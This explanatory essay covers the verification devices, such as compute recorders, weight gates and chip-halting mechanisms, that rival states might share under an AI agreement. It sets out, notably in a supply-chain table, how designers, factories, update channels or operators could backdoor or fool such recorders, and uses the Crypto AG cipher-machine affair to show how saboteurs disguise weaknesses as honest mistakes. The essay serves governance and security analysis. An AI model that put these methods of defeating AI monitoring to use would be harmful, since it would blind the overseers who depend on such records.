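# Compromised neutral security vendors and the certification of AI control systems between rival states

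## Who can vouch for a control system that rival states share

An international agreement to limit or monitor frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would need a way for each state to check that the others comply. A state that holds back while its rival secretly presses ahead may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. Better verification can also make an agreement possible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became a realistic option partly because new ways of verifying missiles emerged late in the Cold War.

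Inspectors can count missiles, but it is much harder to tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that satellite images and intelligence work are of limited use for this. Much of the checking would therefore depend on control subsystems, which are devices or software that monitor, record, limit or stop an AI system.

The clearest example is a device that records what a data centre computes. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes power meters and traffic monitors that operators could add to existing chips. These would send a distant inspector their readings, along with evidence that nobody had tampered with them. Another example is a gate on a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a gate might release them only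 to approved machines, or only when officials from two countries consent. Other mechanisms halt chips, for instance by preventing them from running without a current permit.

Little of this equipment exists in a form that would withstand attack by a determined government. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing hardware that could serve rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

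Even if the engineering works, as optimists expect, each state has to believe that no one who designs, builds or tests the device, or updates its software, has rigged it for the other side.

### The talks between the United States and China

This problem became less hypothetical in September 2026, when China and the United States agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed both commitments in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same two steps using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear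 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same article notes that Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that week. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The two governments also disagree on how far to go, as reflected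 in the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The September list provides for talks but not inspection. If the talks ever produce limits that need checking, some will be far easier to check than others. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more so after five years of serious effort, so the pledge Bessent described would be hard to verify. They judge rules on data-centre computation unverifiable today, but expect the same five years of work to make them verifiable. Data centres are therefore the most likely place for rival states to share a control subsystem.

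### Two states, one recorder

Two rival states, A and B, might agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without telling the other, and that each will accept a recording device in its AI data centres. They would then have to decide who builds the device, who tests it and who updates it.

In each building, one state is the host, whose facility and secrets are under examination, and the other is the inspector, which checks that the host keeps the agreement. (Papers on AI verification often call them the prover and the verifier.) Each state is the host in its own data centres and the inspector in the other's, so each government has both of the following fears.

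The inspector fears a recorder that hides violations. The host owns the building, employs the staff and may have months alone with the device. If B trains a forbidden model while the recorder in B's data centre records nothing unusual, A is worse off than with no recorder, because A has false evidence of compliance and may have slowed its own work in response.

The host fears that the recorder will be used to steal, because a device that can tell one computation from another operates close to the host's models, data and code. Baker and colleagues list these as what a verification scheme has to protect, above all from theft. Even a recorder that takes only the agreed readings can reveal sensitive information. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness it needs to show compliance will make it less secure. According to the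 UN Scientific Advisory Board, the tradeoff is most severe where basic facts, such as the location or capacity of a data centre, could reveal other strategic information.

If the control subsystem can also halt chips, the host also worries that a foreign government could switch off its data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any checking mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use of it.

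These fears are hard to settle because a remedy for one tends to worsen the other. A sealed box that the host cannot open reassures the inspector, but it is also where a host would expect to find a spying device. If the host may open the box and study it, the host can satisfy itself that nothing inside is stealing secrets, but it also learns how to fool the recorder.

### The chain of trust

Neither state can settle its fears by inspecting only the finished recorder, because many parties shape it before and after it arrives. A vendor, the firm that designs or sells the product, draws up the plans. Factories, often belonging to other companies, make the chips and circuit boards. An evaluation laboratory tests the product against a written standard. A certifier, often part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. After installation, an update channel delivers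 new versions of the recorder's software, and an operator runs it from day to day.

Any of them could serve a government, willingly or under legal compulsion, and each would have its own opportunities.

| Link | How it could help the host cheat | How it could help a government spy on or disable the host |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Leave one kind of traffic unrecorded | Build in a hidden command that copies what the recorder sees |
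| Factory | Fit a chip that drops records on a signal | Add a part that transmits data or fails on command |
| Evaluation laboratory | Skip the test that would expose the gap | Find a weakness and tell only its own government |
| Certifier | Approve a standard that leaves the gap out of scope | Certify a design that it knows to be weak |
| Update channel | Send a version that ignores chosen machines | Send a version that leaks secrets or halts chips |
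| Operator | Feed the recorder false signals, or unplug it for "maintenance" | Pass the records to people who have no right to them |

An honest laboratory may catch a dishonest designer, but dishonesty later in the chain is harder to catch because fewer people are left to check for it. A certificate covers one version of a product, and an update can replace that version the following week. A and B could forbid updates, but then any weakness that researchers found in the recorder would never be fixed.

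Some components also have few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so two rivals that wanted the checking built into the chips could hardly use different manufacturers. A separate recorder would give them more choice because it could use simpler parts from other companies. The board adds that states would have to tighten supply-chain security to prevent anyone from altering the chips on their way to a secure site.

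States often lengthen the chain of trust for convenience. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts certificates issued in another without repeating the tests. If state A recognises a third country's certificates, it also relies on laboratories and officials it has never examined.

### Backdoors, flaws and what testing can show

A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately put into a system so that whoever knows about it can read, alter or disable the system. An accidental flaw may have the same effect, and the device itself may hold no evidence of whether a weakness was deliberate.

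A recorder might store its readings in a small memory before sending them on, and lose some when very heavy traffic fills that memory. An engineer in a hurry may have made the memory too small, or B's intelligence service may have asked for that size so that B's staff could flood the recorder just before starting a forbidden training run. A's experts, inspecting the circuit, would see the same undersized memory either way. A competent saboteur has good reason to choose a weakness that looks like a mistake, because the vendor can then apologise, repair it and stay in business.

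A's next step still depends on whether the flaw was deliberate. A repair is enough after an honest mistake, but a deliberate flaw means A has to suspect everything else that came from the same people, including the repair.

It also affects how far A can rely on tests. Suppose an accidental flaw shows up on one input in a million, and testers feed the recorder random inputs. After three million tries, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Suppose instead that a designer has added a backdoor that opens only when the recorder receives one secret 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take roughly 10²² years. The recorder would pass every test that anyone had time to run, and whoever held the number could still control it.

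For the same reason, installing an identical recorder in both countries would give A and B only limited protection. A shared design discourages crude sabotage, because any weakness A plants would also be in A's own data centres. But it does little against a backdoor that can be opened only with a secret key that A alone holds.

Instead of guessing, testers can read the source code, study the circuit plans and cut chips open, and a careful reader might well notice a comparison with a suspicious secret number. But they must also show that the plans they read describe the installed device. Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems how to decide whether a scan of a chip's physical layout matches the code that is supposed to describe it. With a very small and simple device, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that its design never does certain things. This is a good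 argument for keeping a recorder simple, though such a proof doesn't cover a copy that somebody altered in the factory.

A test can prove that the system has a weakness, but a test that finds none makes A only somewhat more confident that the system is sound. Harack and colleagues count the difficulty of proving such negative claims among the basic challenges of checking AI agreements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it necessary for several states to audit the hardware and software together if they are to be confident that there are no secret backdoors. In a joint audit, a weakness would at least have to escape experts who work for opposing governments.

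### The appeal of a neutral party

If tests cannot settle the question, A and B will want to know who made the device and who vouched for it. Neither will want the other to supply the recorder, because the host will expect the inspector's recorder to spy on it, and the inspector will expect the host's to miss what it should record.

A vendor or certifier from a neutral country seems to address both worries. It has no forbidden training run to hide and no use for either side's models. It also has a commercial reason to stay neutral, since a security firm caught working for one government could expect to lose its customers everywhere else. One neutral evaluation could serve both states, and neither would have to give its rival's engineers a device to take apart.

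The hard part may be finding a party that rival states all trust to vouch for the system. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that checks built into hardware are especially attractive where states cannot identify such an auditor. That is reasonable, but someone has to design, manufacture and certify the hardware, and the states would need to trust them too.

Neutrality is also weaker evidence of a vendor's trustworthiness than it seems. A country's foreign policy is public, but a firm's ownership, its engineers' private loyalties and its government's favours to friendly intelligence services may be hidden. A vendor that both A and B trust is an especially valuable target, because whoever gains control of it gets into the data centres of both. Governments around the world once bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, while the American and West German intelligence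 services secretly owned it.

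## How Crypto AG's cipher machines were made readable

American influence over Crypto AG's machines began almost twenty years before the CIA and the BND, the German foreign intelligence service, bought the firm in 1970. Much of the evidence comes from the people who ran the operation. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a 96-page internal history that the CIA finished in 2004 and an oral history that BND officials compiled in 2008. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. But the CIA history reached reporters through a leak, as *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) points out. The decrypted messages are still secret, so outsiders have to compare the story with surviving machines, former employees' memories and older declassified papers instead.

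### An agreement with nothing on paper

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War from the M-209, a small hand-cranked cipher machine. An American factory built about 140,000 of them for the US Army. A cipher machine scrambles a message according to a key, a setting that the sender and receiver share. On Hagelin's machines, the key was largely an arrangement of small pins on a set of wheels. As the wheels turned, the pins determined how the machine changed each letter.

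American codebreakers could solve these machines, and most governments used them. But in February 1951, Hagelin sent the Americans a prototype whose wheels moved irregularly, and their existing methods failed on it. He planned to sell a machine of this kind as the CX-52. A declassified draft history by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency formed in 1952, records the fear that his newer machines would make previously readable sources unreadable.

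William Friedman, the US government's leading cryptologist, had known Hagelin since the 1930s. According to Miller, the two friends shook hands on a first secret agreement over dinner in Washington in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and would receive up to $700,000 to make up for lost sales. *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) uses Friedman's papers, which the NSA released in 2014 with many passages blacked out, to reconstruct what followed. Friedman's superiors turned the plan down, but Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted it and kept telling the Americans what his customers were buying. Friedman brought a new offer to Hagelin's home in Zug in February 1955, and Hagelin agreed at once. When Friedman suggested a letter of confirmation from the NSA's director, Hagelin replied that he wanted nothing on paper.

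During that visit, they also agreed on secret names for the versions of the CX-52. The wheels of the CX-52a moved irregularly, by zero to five steps at a time. On the CX-52b, all the wheels moved by the same number of steps, which made it weaker. The CX-52c was compatible with the old machines and was the weakest of all. The final letter did not appear on the machine's nameplate, so a government could own a genuine CX-52 without the irregular wheel movement that had alarmed the Americans. Hagelin told Friedman that Belgium had more than 200 of the CX-52a, while Brazil had 60 of the CX-52c and Argentina had 13.

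The agreement was fragile. The NSA did not want to give Hagelin a list of forbidden countries, because it would have shown him whom the agency was spying on. Unsold machines were piling up in Hagelin's warehouse, and by late 1957 he had quietly sold 347 of them to countries in Asia and the Middle East that the Americans wanted him to refuse.

### The 1960 licence

The CIA put the arrangement in writing on 10 November 1960. According to *Operation RUBICON*, a detailed account by the same two researchers, who run the online Crypto Museum, Hagelin kept his company and could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland. A chart attached to the agreement set out what everyone else could buy. Accounts of the payments differ. Crypto Museum gives $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year for consultancy, while Miller gives $855,000 and an annual retainer of $70,000.

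Some customers already had machines that were too secure for the NSA's purposes. Brazil had bought a version of the CX-52 that enciphered each message with a tape of random characters. Nobody can break such a cipher if operators use each tape only once and keep it secret. After the NSA admitted that it was interested in Latin America, Hagelin persuaded Brazil to exchange these machines for a readable model, meaning one whose messages the NSA could decrypt although the user believed them secure.

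The agencies also used the instruction manuals to make the machines easier to break. Some arrangements of the pins made a CX-52 repeat its sequence early, which helped codebreakers. *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (Swiss National Museum, 2020) describes how the NSA exploited this by producing "alternative" manuals for Crypto AG. Hagelin and Friedman had discussed NSA-written manuals in 1955, but according to Crypto Museum, the agencies decided to rewrite the manuals in 1963. Customers in different countries would then get different ideas of what secure operation meant. An inspector could have taken such a machine apart and found nothing wrong with it, because the weakness was in the operators' training.

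Until 1965 the operation had mostly kept good machines away from certain countries. That year the NSA mathematician Peter Jenks altered the machine itself so that it could be broken. His version, the CX-52M, took longer to repeat, so it looked like an improvement, but its wheels moved in a pattern that he could predict and attack. Crypto AG sold it to those same countries and advertised it as more secure. Hagelin knew it was not but kept quiet, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

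### A small shift register

By the mid-1960s, electronic circuits were replacing wheels, and Crypto AG had almost no experience with electronics. The standard component was the shift register, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, every bit moves along one place and the last one becomes the output. The circuit then fills the empty cell with the sum of certain other cells, modulo 2, which means that 1 + 1 = 0.

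Take a register with four cells and the rule

s(t+4) = s(t+1) + s(t) (modulo 2),

where s(t) is the output at step t, counting from zero. If the cells start as 1, 0, 0, 0, the next bit is 0 + 1 = 1, the one after it is 0 + 0 = 0, and the register produces

1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1

before it returns to 1, 0, 0, 0 and starts again. The period is 15, the longest that four cells allow. They can hold 16 different patterns, but a register full of zeros would produce zeros for ever. The output also looks well mixed. It has eight ones and seven zeros, and every pattern of four bits except 0000 occurs once per cycle.

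To encipher a message, the machine adds this stream of key bits to the message bits. For example, the message 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 and the key bits 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 give the ciphertext 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0. The receiver has the same register with the same starting pattern, so can produce the same key bits and add them again to recover the message.

An eavesdropper who can guess part of the message, perhaps because every telegram from an embassy opens with the same words, can add the guess to the cipher text and obtain the key bits for that part. Cryptologists call this a known-plaintext attack. Suppose that the eavesdropper obtains the eight key bits above and knows that the register has four cells, but doesn't know the rule. The rule must have the form

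s(t+4) = a·s(t) + b·s(t+1) + c·s(t+2) + d·s(t+3),

where a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1. The eight bits give four equations:

- From s(4): 1 = a·1 + b·0 + c·0 + d·0, so a = 1.
- From s(5): 0 = a·0 + b·0 + c·0 + d·1, so d = 0.
- From s(6): 0 = a·0 + b·0 + c·1 + d·0, so c = 0.
- From s(7): 1 = a·0 + b·1 + c·0 + d·0, so b = 1.

The eavesdropper now has the rule and can calculate every other key bit. Making the register longer does not help much. A register with 100 cells can run for about 10³⁰ bits before it repeats, but 200 known bits are enough to reconstruct it. Designers therefore combine several registers or use more complicated rules, and the machine's security depends on how well they do it.

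A short period is a separate weakness. If the key bits repeat, an eavesdropper can add two stretches of cipher text that are one period apart. This cancels the key and leaves the sum of two messages, from which codebreakers can often work out both.

Jenks had something like this in mind for electronic machines. According to Miller, he saw that a clever mathematician could design a circuit that seemed to produce endless random characters but repeated at short enough intervals for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The real designs were more complex than the four-cell example and are not fully public. Crypto Museum's *H-460* includes photographs of one such machine's circuit boards and an appeal for a detailed description of its algorithm.

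### The NSA as designer

The H-460 was Crypto AG's first machine built around a shift register, and the NSA delivered the first version of its algorithm in March 1965. Miller dates the machine's launch to 1967, but Crypto Museum reports that the first 82 machines of an Italian army order for 280 arrived only in 1970. They were so sensitive to vibration and temperature changes that Italy sent them all back. The German company Siemens helped redesign the electronics, and Crypto AG released the machine again in 1972. It also sold a related device for teleprinter lines, the T-450, which used a similar algorithm.

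The NSA kept its methods even from its German partners. In 1972, when the BND already owned half of Crypto AG, the NSA refused to tell Germany's codebreaking authority, the ZfCh, how to break the H-460. It agreed to explain the method the following spring, on condition that nobody wrote it down.

For the next generation, the HC-500 series, Motorola programmed an NSA algorithm into a microprocessor. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-570* describes two versions of the algorithm, a secure one intended for NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, and a readable one for nearly everyone else. Buyers would have had trouble telling them apart because the difference was in the program, not the visible machinery. Over the years the NSA also removed several NATO members, including Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey, from the list for secure machines. The BND objected to selling readable equipment to allies.

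In the BND history, Miller found the principles that the partners adopted around 1980 for their rigged algorithms. A weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", and if a customer found it anyway, it had to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". Statistical tests are fairly easy to pass. Even the four-cell register produces a good balance of ones and zeros, although eight bits are enough to break it. The second principle confirms that real saboteurs choose weaknesses that look like mistakes.

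### Fixes that the NSA could still read

Italy and Egypt, customers with capable cryptologists of their own, had both discovered the weakness in the H-460 by 1976, and they demanded an explanation. Heinz Wagner, Crypto AG's chief executive, had the machines returned to the factory, where the company installed a new algorithm by Dave Frasier of the NSA. Each country received its own variant so that it could not use its knowledge of the machine to read a neighbour's messages. The new algorithm was stronger, but the NSA could still break it with more computing power.

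The fix therefore stopped the old attack, and a customer who tried that attack again might reasonably have concluded that the machine was now secure. To discover that it was not, the customer would have needed to find a different attack on a different algorithm. A state that accepted a vendor's repair to a faulty AI recorder would face the same difficulty.

Egypt complained again in the autumn of 1978, this time about the T-450, shortly after the Camp David peace talks with Israel, during which the NSA had been reading President Sadat's messages to Cairo. Crypto Museum's *T-450* describes the confusion that followed. Crypto AG's head of research offered the Egyptians a different device, but the NSA insisted that he withdraw the offer because that device was secure. Frasier quickly wrote a new algorithm for the T-450. Meanwhile Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know who owned the company,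 had repaired the algorithm himself, and the NSA could not break his version. After an argument inside the company, the Egyptians got Frasier's version. The head of research took it to Cairo and pretended that he had invented it.

A few months later, in February 1979, Spörndli found that the HC-500 machines were vulnerable to a known-plaintext attack. Anyone with about 100 characters of a message and the matching ciphertext could break them. The NSA had intended the algorithm to last for at least 20 years, and Crypto AG had already sold more than 1,700 machines in less than two years. Frasier designed another replacement, which defeated Spörndli's attack. Technicians had to solder three new memory chips into the HC-520, a portable model. Crypto Museum estimates that the company made about 700 HC-520s. The NSA and the ZfCh could still break the new algorithm, but it took them considerably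 more work.

Argentina's navy discovered the same weakness in June 1979 and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. He offered the NSA's fix and the navy accepted it. According to Crypto Museum, the Argentines wanted to use the weakness against neighbouring countries and asked Crypto AG not to warn those countries. Customers with this aim had a reason to keep a discovery secret, so other governments had to find the weakness themselves.

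### Engineers who did their jobs too well

Most of Crypto AG's staff did not know about the operation, and more capable employees caused more trouble for it. Peter Frutiger, the head of research until 1977, repaired the MCC-314 data encryptor after Austria and Yugoslavia found a weakness that the ZfCh had planted in it. He also repaired a voice encryptor that the Syrian army used. Its backdoor was unusually crude, with the key hidden in the signal that synchronised the two devices at the start of each call. Syrian traffic suddenly became unreadable, the NSA complained, and Wagner fired Frutiger in March 1977. The CIA was furious with Wagner because it would have preferred to keep Frutiger on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

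Frutiger gave a different account in a 2020 newspaper interview. He said he had known about the operation and worked with the CIA and the NSA, and that he left because his conscience troubled him. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola, at which officers from both agencies posed as consultants, support his claim to have known, but they don't settle whether he left by choice or was forced out.

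Firing him did not solve the problem. In late 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two visiting Crypto AG employees how they had broken the MCC-314. Two people from the NSA flew to Frankfurt with a suitable fix, but learned that the company's engineers had already given the customer their own.

That year Wagner also hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and Spörndli began attacking the company's own products, and she later broke the replacement algorithm for the HC-500. For the HC-740, she designed an algorithm that the NSA could not break. The factory had built 50 machines with it before managers noticed. They put a rigged algorithm into the rest and sold those 50 to banks, which the agencies did not regard as targets.

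Spörndli told Miller that the algorithms "always looked fishy". Wagner eventually admitted to a few of the researchers that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They assumed that the German government was imposing restrictions, which seems to have calmed them. So people inside the company repeatedly found weaknesses that outside testers might have missed, but they didn't choose the machines' algorithms and had no safe way to tell customers.

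### The mathematician

The agencies wanted someone prestigious enough to control the research department and skilled enough to hide the weaknesses better. Swedish intelligence suggested Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor. In 1979 he travelled to Munich for what he thought was a job interview with Crypto AG and Siemens. When the others went to lunch, a BND officer asked him whether he now understood who really owned the company, and Widman agreed to join the operation before leaving the room.

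Widman became Crypto AG's scientific adviser. Every six weeks he met people from the NSA and the ZfCh, agreed on changes to the algorithms, and took the plans back to the company's engineers. He also had to weaken secure algorithms his colleagues had designed and persuade them that this was necessary. Crypto Museum describes that as the hardest part of his job.

He was disarmingly open with customers. He agreed that the old algorithms were weak, explained that they dated from before his time, and promised to fix them. His replacement for the HC-500 came out in 1981. It could withstand an advanced known-plaintext attack, but the agencies could exploit it as easily as before.

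Widman's reputation mattered most after the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina had become convinced that its Crypto AG equipment had helped the British, and called him to Buenos Aires. The Argentines had also been using two insecure, old-fashioned voice scramblers, one from Crypto AG and the other from Datotek. Widman said that the NSA had probably broken a scrambler, but that the HC-500 machines were unbreakable. The plausible claim about the scrambler made his lie about the HC-500 more convincing. After a long debate, the Argentines accepted his explanation and kept buying from Crypto AG.

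A customer in that position was relying on a real expert. Widman understood the algorithms better than almost anyone and was willing to discuss their faults, but the customer could not check who Widman worked for.

### How much the agencies read

In 1977, according to Crypto Museum's account of the leaked documents, the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of all the cipher messages it intercepted. Without the operation, the estimate was 29 per cent or less. The account also breaks down the results for different kinds of machine at the end of the decade:

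| Machines | Share of intercepted messages that the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| Electronic machines that the agencies had influenced | 96% |
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| New machines from Gretag, a Swiss rival outside the agencies' control | About 7% |

These are the intelligence services' own figures, and outsiders cannot check them. Miller warns that the histories reflect the biases of the people who designed the operation. The estimate of 29 per cent is the least certain because it depends on what customers would have bought instead. If they had all bought from Gretag, the NSA would have read very little, but some might have chosen other weak machines or used good ones badly. The gap between 96 and 50 per cent suggests that designing the algorithm worked much better than controlling sales and manuals.

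Other evidence supports this. Miller reports that Crypto AG machines at times accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. This is a share of decoded messages only, so it is not directly comparable with the 57 per cent. Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, told Miller that the agency could answer President Carter's questions about Iran's reactions roughly 85 per cent of the time. Iran and Algeria, the intermediary in the talks, both used Crypto AG machines.

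The Crypto AG operation fooled more than a hundred governments, including some with good codebreakers, but not the main rivals of the United States. The Soviet Union and China correctly suspected that the company had ties to the West, and they never bought its machines. A neutral vendor of AI recorders would have to convince customers like these.

### Who else got in

The agencies could not prevent others from finding these weaknesses. Unlike the backdoor in the later random-number generator Dual EC, they could be exploited without a secret key held only by the NSA, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could look for a way to break the ciphers. Crypto Museum considers it likely that Cuba could break at least some H-460 messages from 1984, which would mean that both sides in the Cold War could read some of the machine's traffic. In 1988 the Cubans shared their analysis and decryption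 software with the Stasi, East Germany's security service. It is unclear whether the Cubans had found the weakness that the NSA designed or a different one.

Iraq also read Iranian messages from the T-450, with help from the Soviet KGB, soon after Iran bought the machines in 1983. That case is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because Iranian operators had been sending several messages with the same key, a mistake that can make messages readable even when the cipher is good.

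Germany deliberately passed on its knowledge of rigged devices. In *Maximator*, Jacobs (2020) described a secret alliance in which Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden cooperated on intercepting and breaking foreign messages. According to Jacobs, the other members benefited from this knowledge, which Germany supplied through its share in Crypto AG.

This knowledge may have affected the Falklands War. Miller, relying on the CIA history, writes that the United States passed intelligence about Argentina to Britain. Crypto Museum, citing Jacobs, reports that the NSA refused to help the British, and that the Dutch navy instead showed them how to read Argentina's Crypto AG and Datotek systems. The accounts conflict unless the Americans shared finished reports but refused to explain how to break the ciphers. If Crypto Museum's account is right, the Netherlands, which had never owned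 any part of Crypto AG, gave Britain the means to read a Crypto AG customer's messages during a war.

The BND, which had co-owned Crypto AG with the CIA, left the partnership in the early 1990s on the understanding that it would continue to receive intelligence from the operation. The CIA maintains that it kept its word, but a BND officer recalled that the Americans "improved" some of the algorithms and the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them.

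## What neutral Switzerland knew about Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin moved his business from Stockholm to Zug around 1950, partly because Swedish taxes were high and Swedish intelligence would not approve sales to Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt. According to Crypto Museum, he wanted a base with fewer export restrictions. The move also gave customers a reason to trust him. Switzerland belonged to no military alliance, so few governments expected a threat from there.

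The fullest account of what the Swiss authorities knew is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. The delegation questioned 32 current and former officials, read secret Swiss files and obtained the CIA's history of the operation. It had no doubt that the history was genuine, but found the passages about Switzerland often imprecise and some details demonstrably false, probably because its American writers knew little about the Swiss state. The Swiss files are therefore better evidence for events in Bern.

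### How the owners stayed hidden

Hagelin himself had set up most of the structure that hid Crypto AG's ownership, to save tax. From 1950 a holding company in Liechtenstein was to own Crypto AG, and on paper the holding company belonged to an entity run by a local law firm, Marxer and Goop. The real ownership lay in bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them, so no register has to name the owner. The lawyers passed these shares to Hagelin's foundation with a form that left the new owner's name blank. If anyone asked, the lawyers could reply that they did not discuss their clients' affairs.

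The CIA and the BND reused this structure in June 1970, when they bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, in equal shares. A Munich trustee company, Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, bought the rights from Hagelin's foundation with money from the office that managed the German government's property. The trustee gave the ownership papers to that office, which gave them to the BND. On 12 June the BND transferred half of the shares to the CIA. Crypto Museum's reconstruction shows how little each participant knew:

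| Participant | Whom it took to be the owner |
|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop | The Munich trustee |
| The Munich trustee | The German federal property office |
| French and Swedish intelligence | Siemens |

Siemens had considered buying half of Crypto AG but withdrew in December 1969. It agreed instead to pose as the owner if anyone became too curious. This was believable because Siemens also supplied an advisory board that helped Crypto AG with new products. The two agencies did not tell the Swiss government, so that the government could plausibly deny knowledge, although they assumed Hagelin would tell it himself.

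The BND withdrew after the arrest of a Crypto AG salesman in Iran put the operation at risk. The GPDel dates the German withdrawal to the end of 1993, while Crypto Museum lists the CIA as sole owner from 30 June 1994. The earlier date may refer to the decision and the later one to the formal transfer. In 2018 the company was split between CyOne Security, which took over the work for the Swiss authorities, and Crypto International, which took over the foreign business. Andreas Linde, the Swedish investor behind Crypto International, told Miller that he had not known about the CIA.

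### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Iran arrested the salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He did not know who owned his employer. According to Miller, the BND secretly provided the $1 million that secured his release, because the CIA refused to pay what it considered a ransom.

Bühler returned to Switzerland in January 1993. The federal police questioned him that month about the Iranian accusations but did not pursue the matter. Crypto AG dismissed him in the spring, and journalists began covering his story. By March 1994 the company faced public accusations, both true, that foreign intelligence services controlled it and that it had rigged its machines. The police had already heard both accusations.

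### Two inquiries that proved nothing

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development, evidently Peter Frutiger, contacted the federal police through senior army officers he knew from military service. He told the police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered it to build weaknesses into machines for export.

The police asked the army's signals office to investigate. In April 1979 the office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which was sensible because the accusation concerned exports and Switzerland's own machines might have been sound. But finding a country willing to help took so long that in March 1980 the head of the police put off any criminal investigation. The office got a suitable machine from a neighbouring state in 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though it had noticed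 that the machine's logic circuit did not match the description in the user manual.

That mismatch could have come from a rigged algorithm or merely a badly edited manual. It is not public which model the office examined, or whether that machine was readable. Either way, government specialists studied a machine for about a year without reaching a conclusion, even though they had been told what to look for and had no known reason to protect the company. The office then concentrated on the security of Switzerland's own equipment and had no staff left for the police's question.

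The second inquiry relied on witnesses. Between March and November 1994 the police questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers of Crypto AG. Only two could describe alleged tampering, and the others had just heard rumours. There were hints that the company sold encryption of two different qualities, and it was reluctant to name its owners. The police could trace the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. The final report, dated 3 May 1995, stated that they had been unable to identify the true owners.

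The police might have learned more from documents. If Marxer and Goop had opened its files, the police would have found the Munich trustee, who could have led them to a German government office. That link alone would have discredited the company's claim to be neutral. The American half of the ownership would have been much harder to find, because it rested on a memorandum between two intelligence agencies. But the police needed cooperation from Liechtenstein and Germany, and the people who knew most had strong reasons to keep quiet.

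The GPDel found no evidence that politicians had obstructed or steered the inquiry. The justice minister, Arnold Koller, was dissatisfied with the result, and his department kept trying to find out who owned Crypto AG after the police had finished. It had hoped for help from Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who also sat on the company's board. According to the CIA history and other files, the company's managers told Stucky the truth in spring 1994. He denied this in 2020. According to the same history, Stucky told the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger. Villiger thought he had probably talked to Stucky about the company but did not remember learning who owned it. The delegation could not establish what the two men had said.

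In July 1997 the police sent Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive inquiry. This gave the CIA-owned company an official Swiss document to show worried customers, which could mislead them even if everything in it was true.

### The service that already knew

In autumn 1993 Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, the SND, found out that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. When the police investigated, the SND told them it had no indication that foreign services were behind the company. In March 1994 it sent Villiger a note about the Bühler affair without telling him who owned the company. The GPDel concluded that the SND had put its own intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans above the criminal investigation, a choice that politicians should have made.

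The SND, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, wanted to be able to break the encryption of Crypto AG's machines on its own. It collected technical details of the weak algorithms and lists of the customers who had bought them. After it became a civilian agency in 2001, it secured lasting access to this knowledge with the Americans' agreement. Swiss military units intercepted foreign radio and, increasingly, satellite traffic, and the SND used its knowledge of the machines to read some of it. The parliamentary delegation that investigated the affair knew of specific cases in which Switzerland had benefited greatly. The SND's knowledge also gave Switzerland something to trade with other intelligence services.

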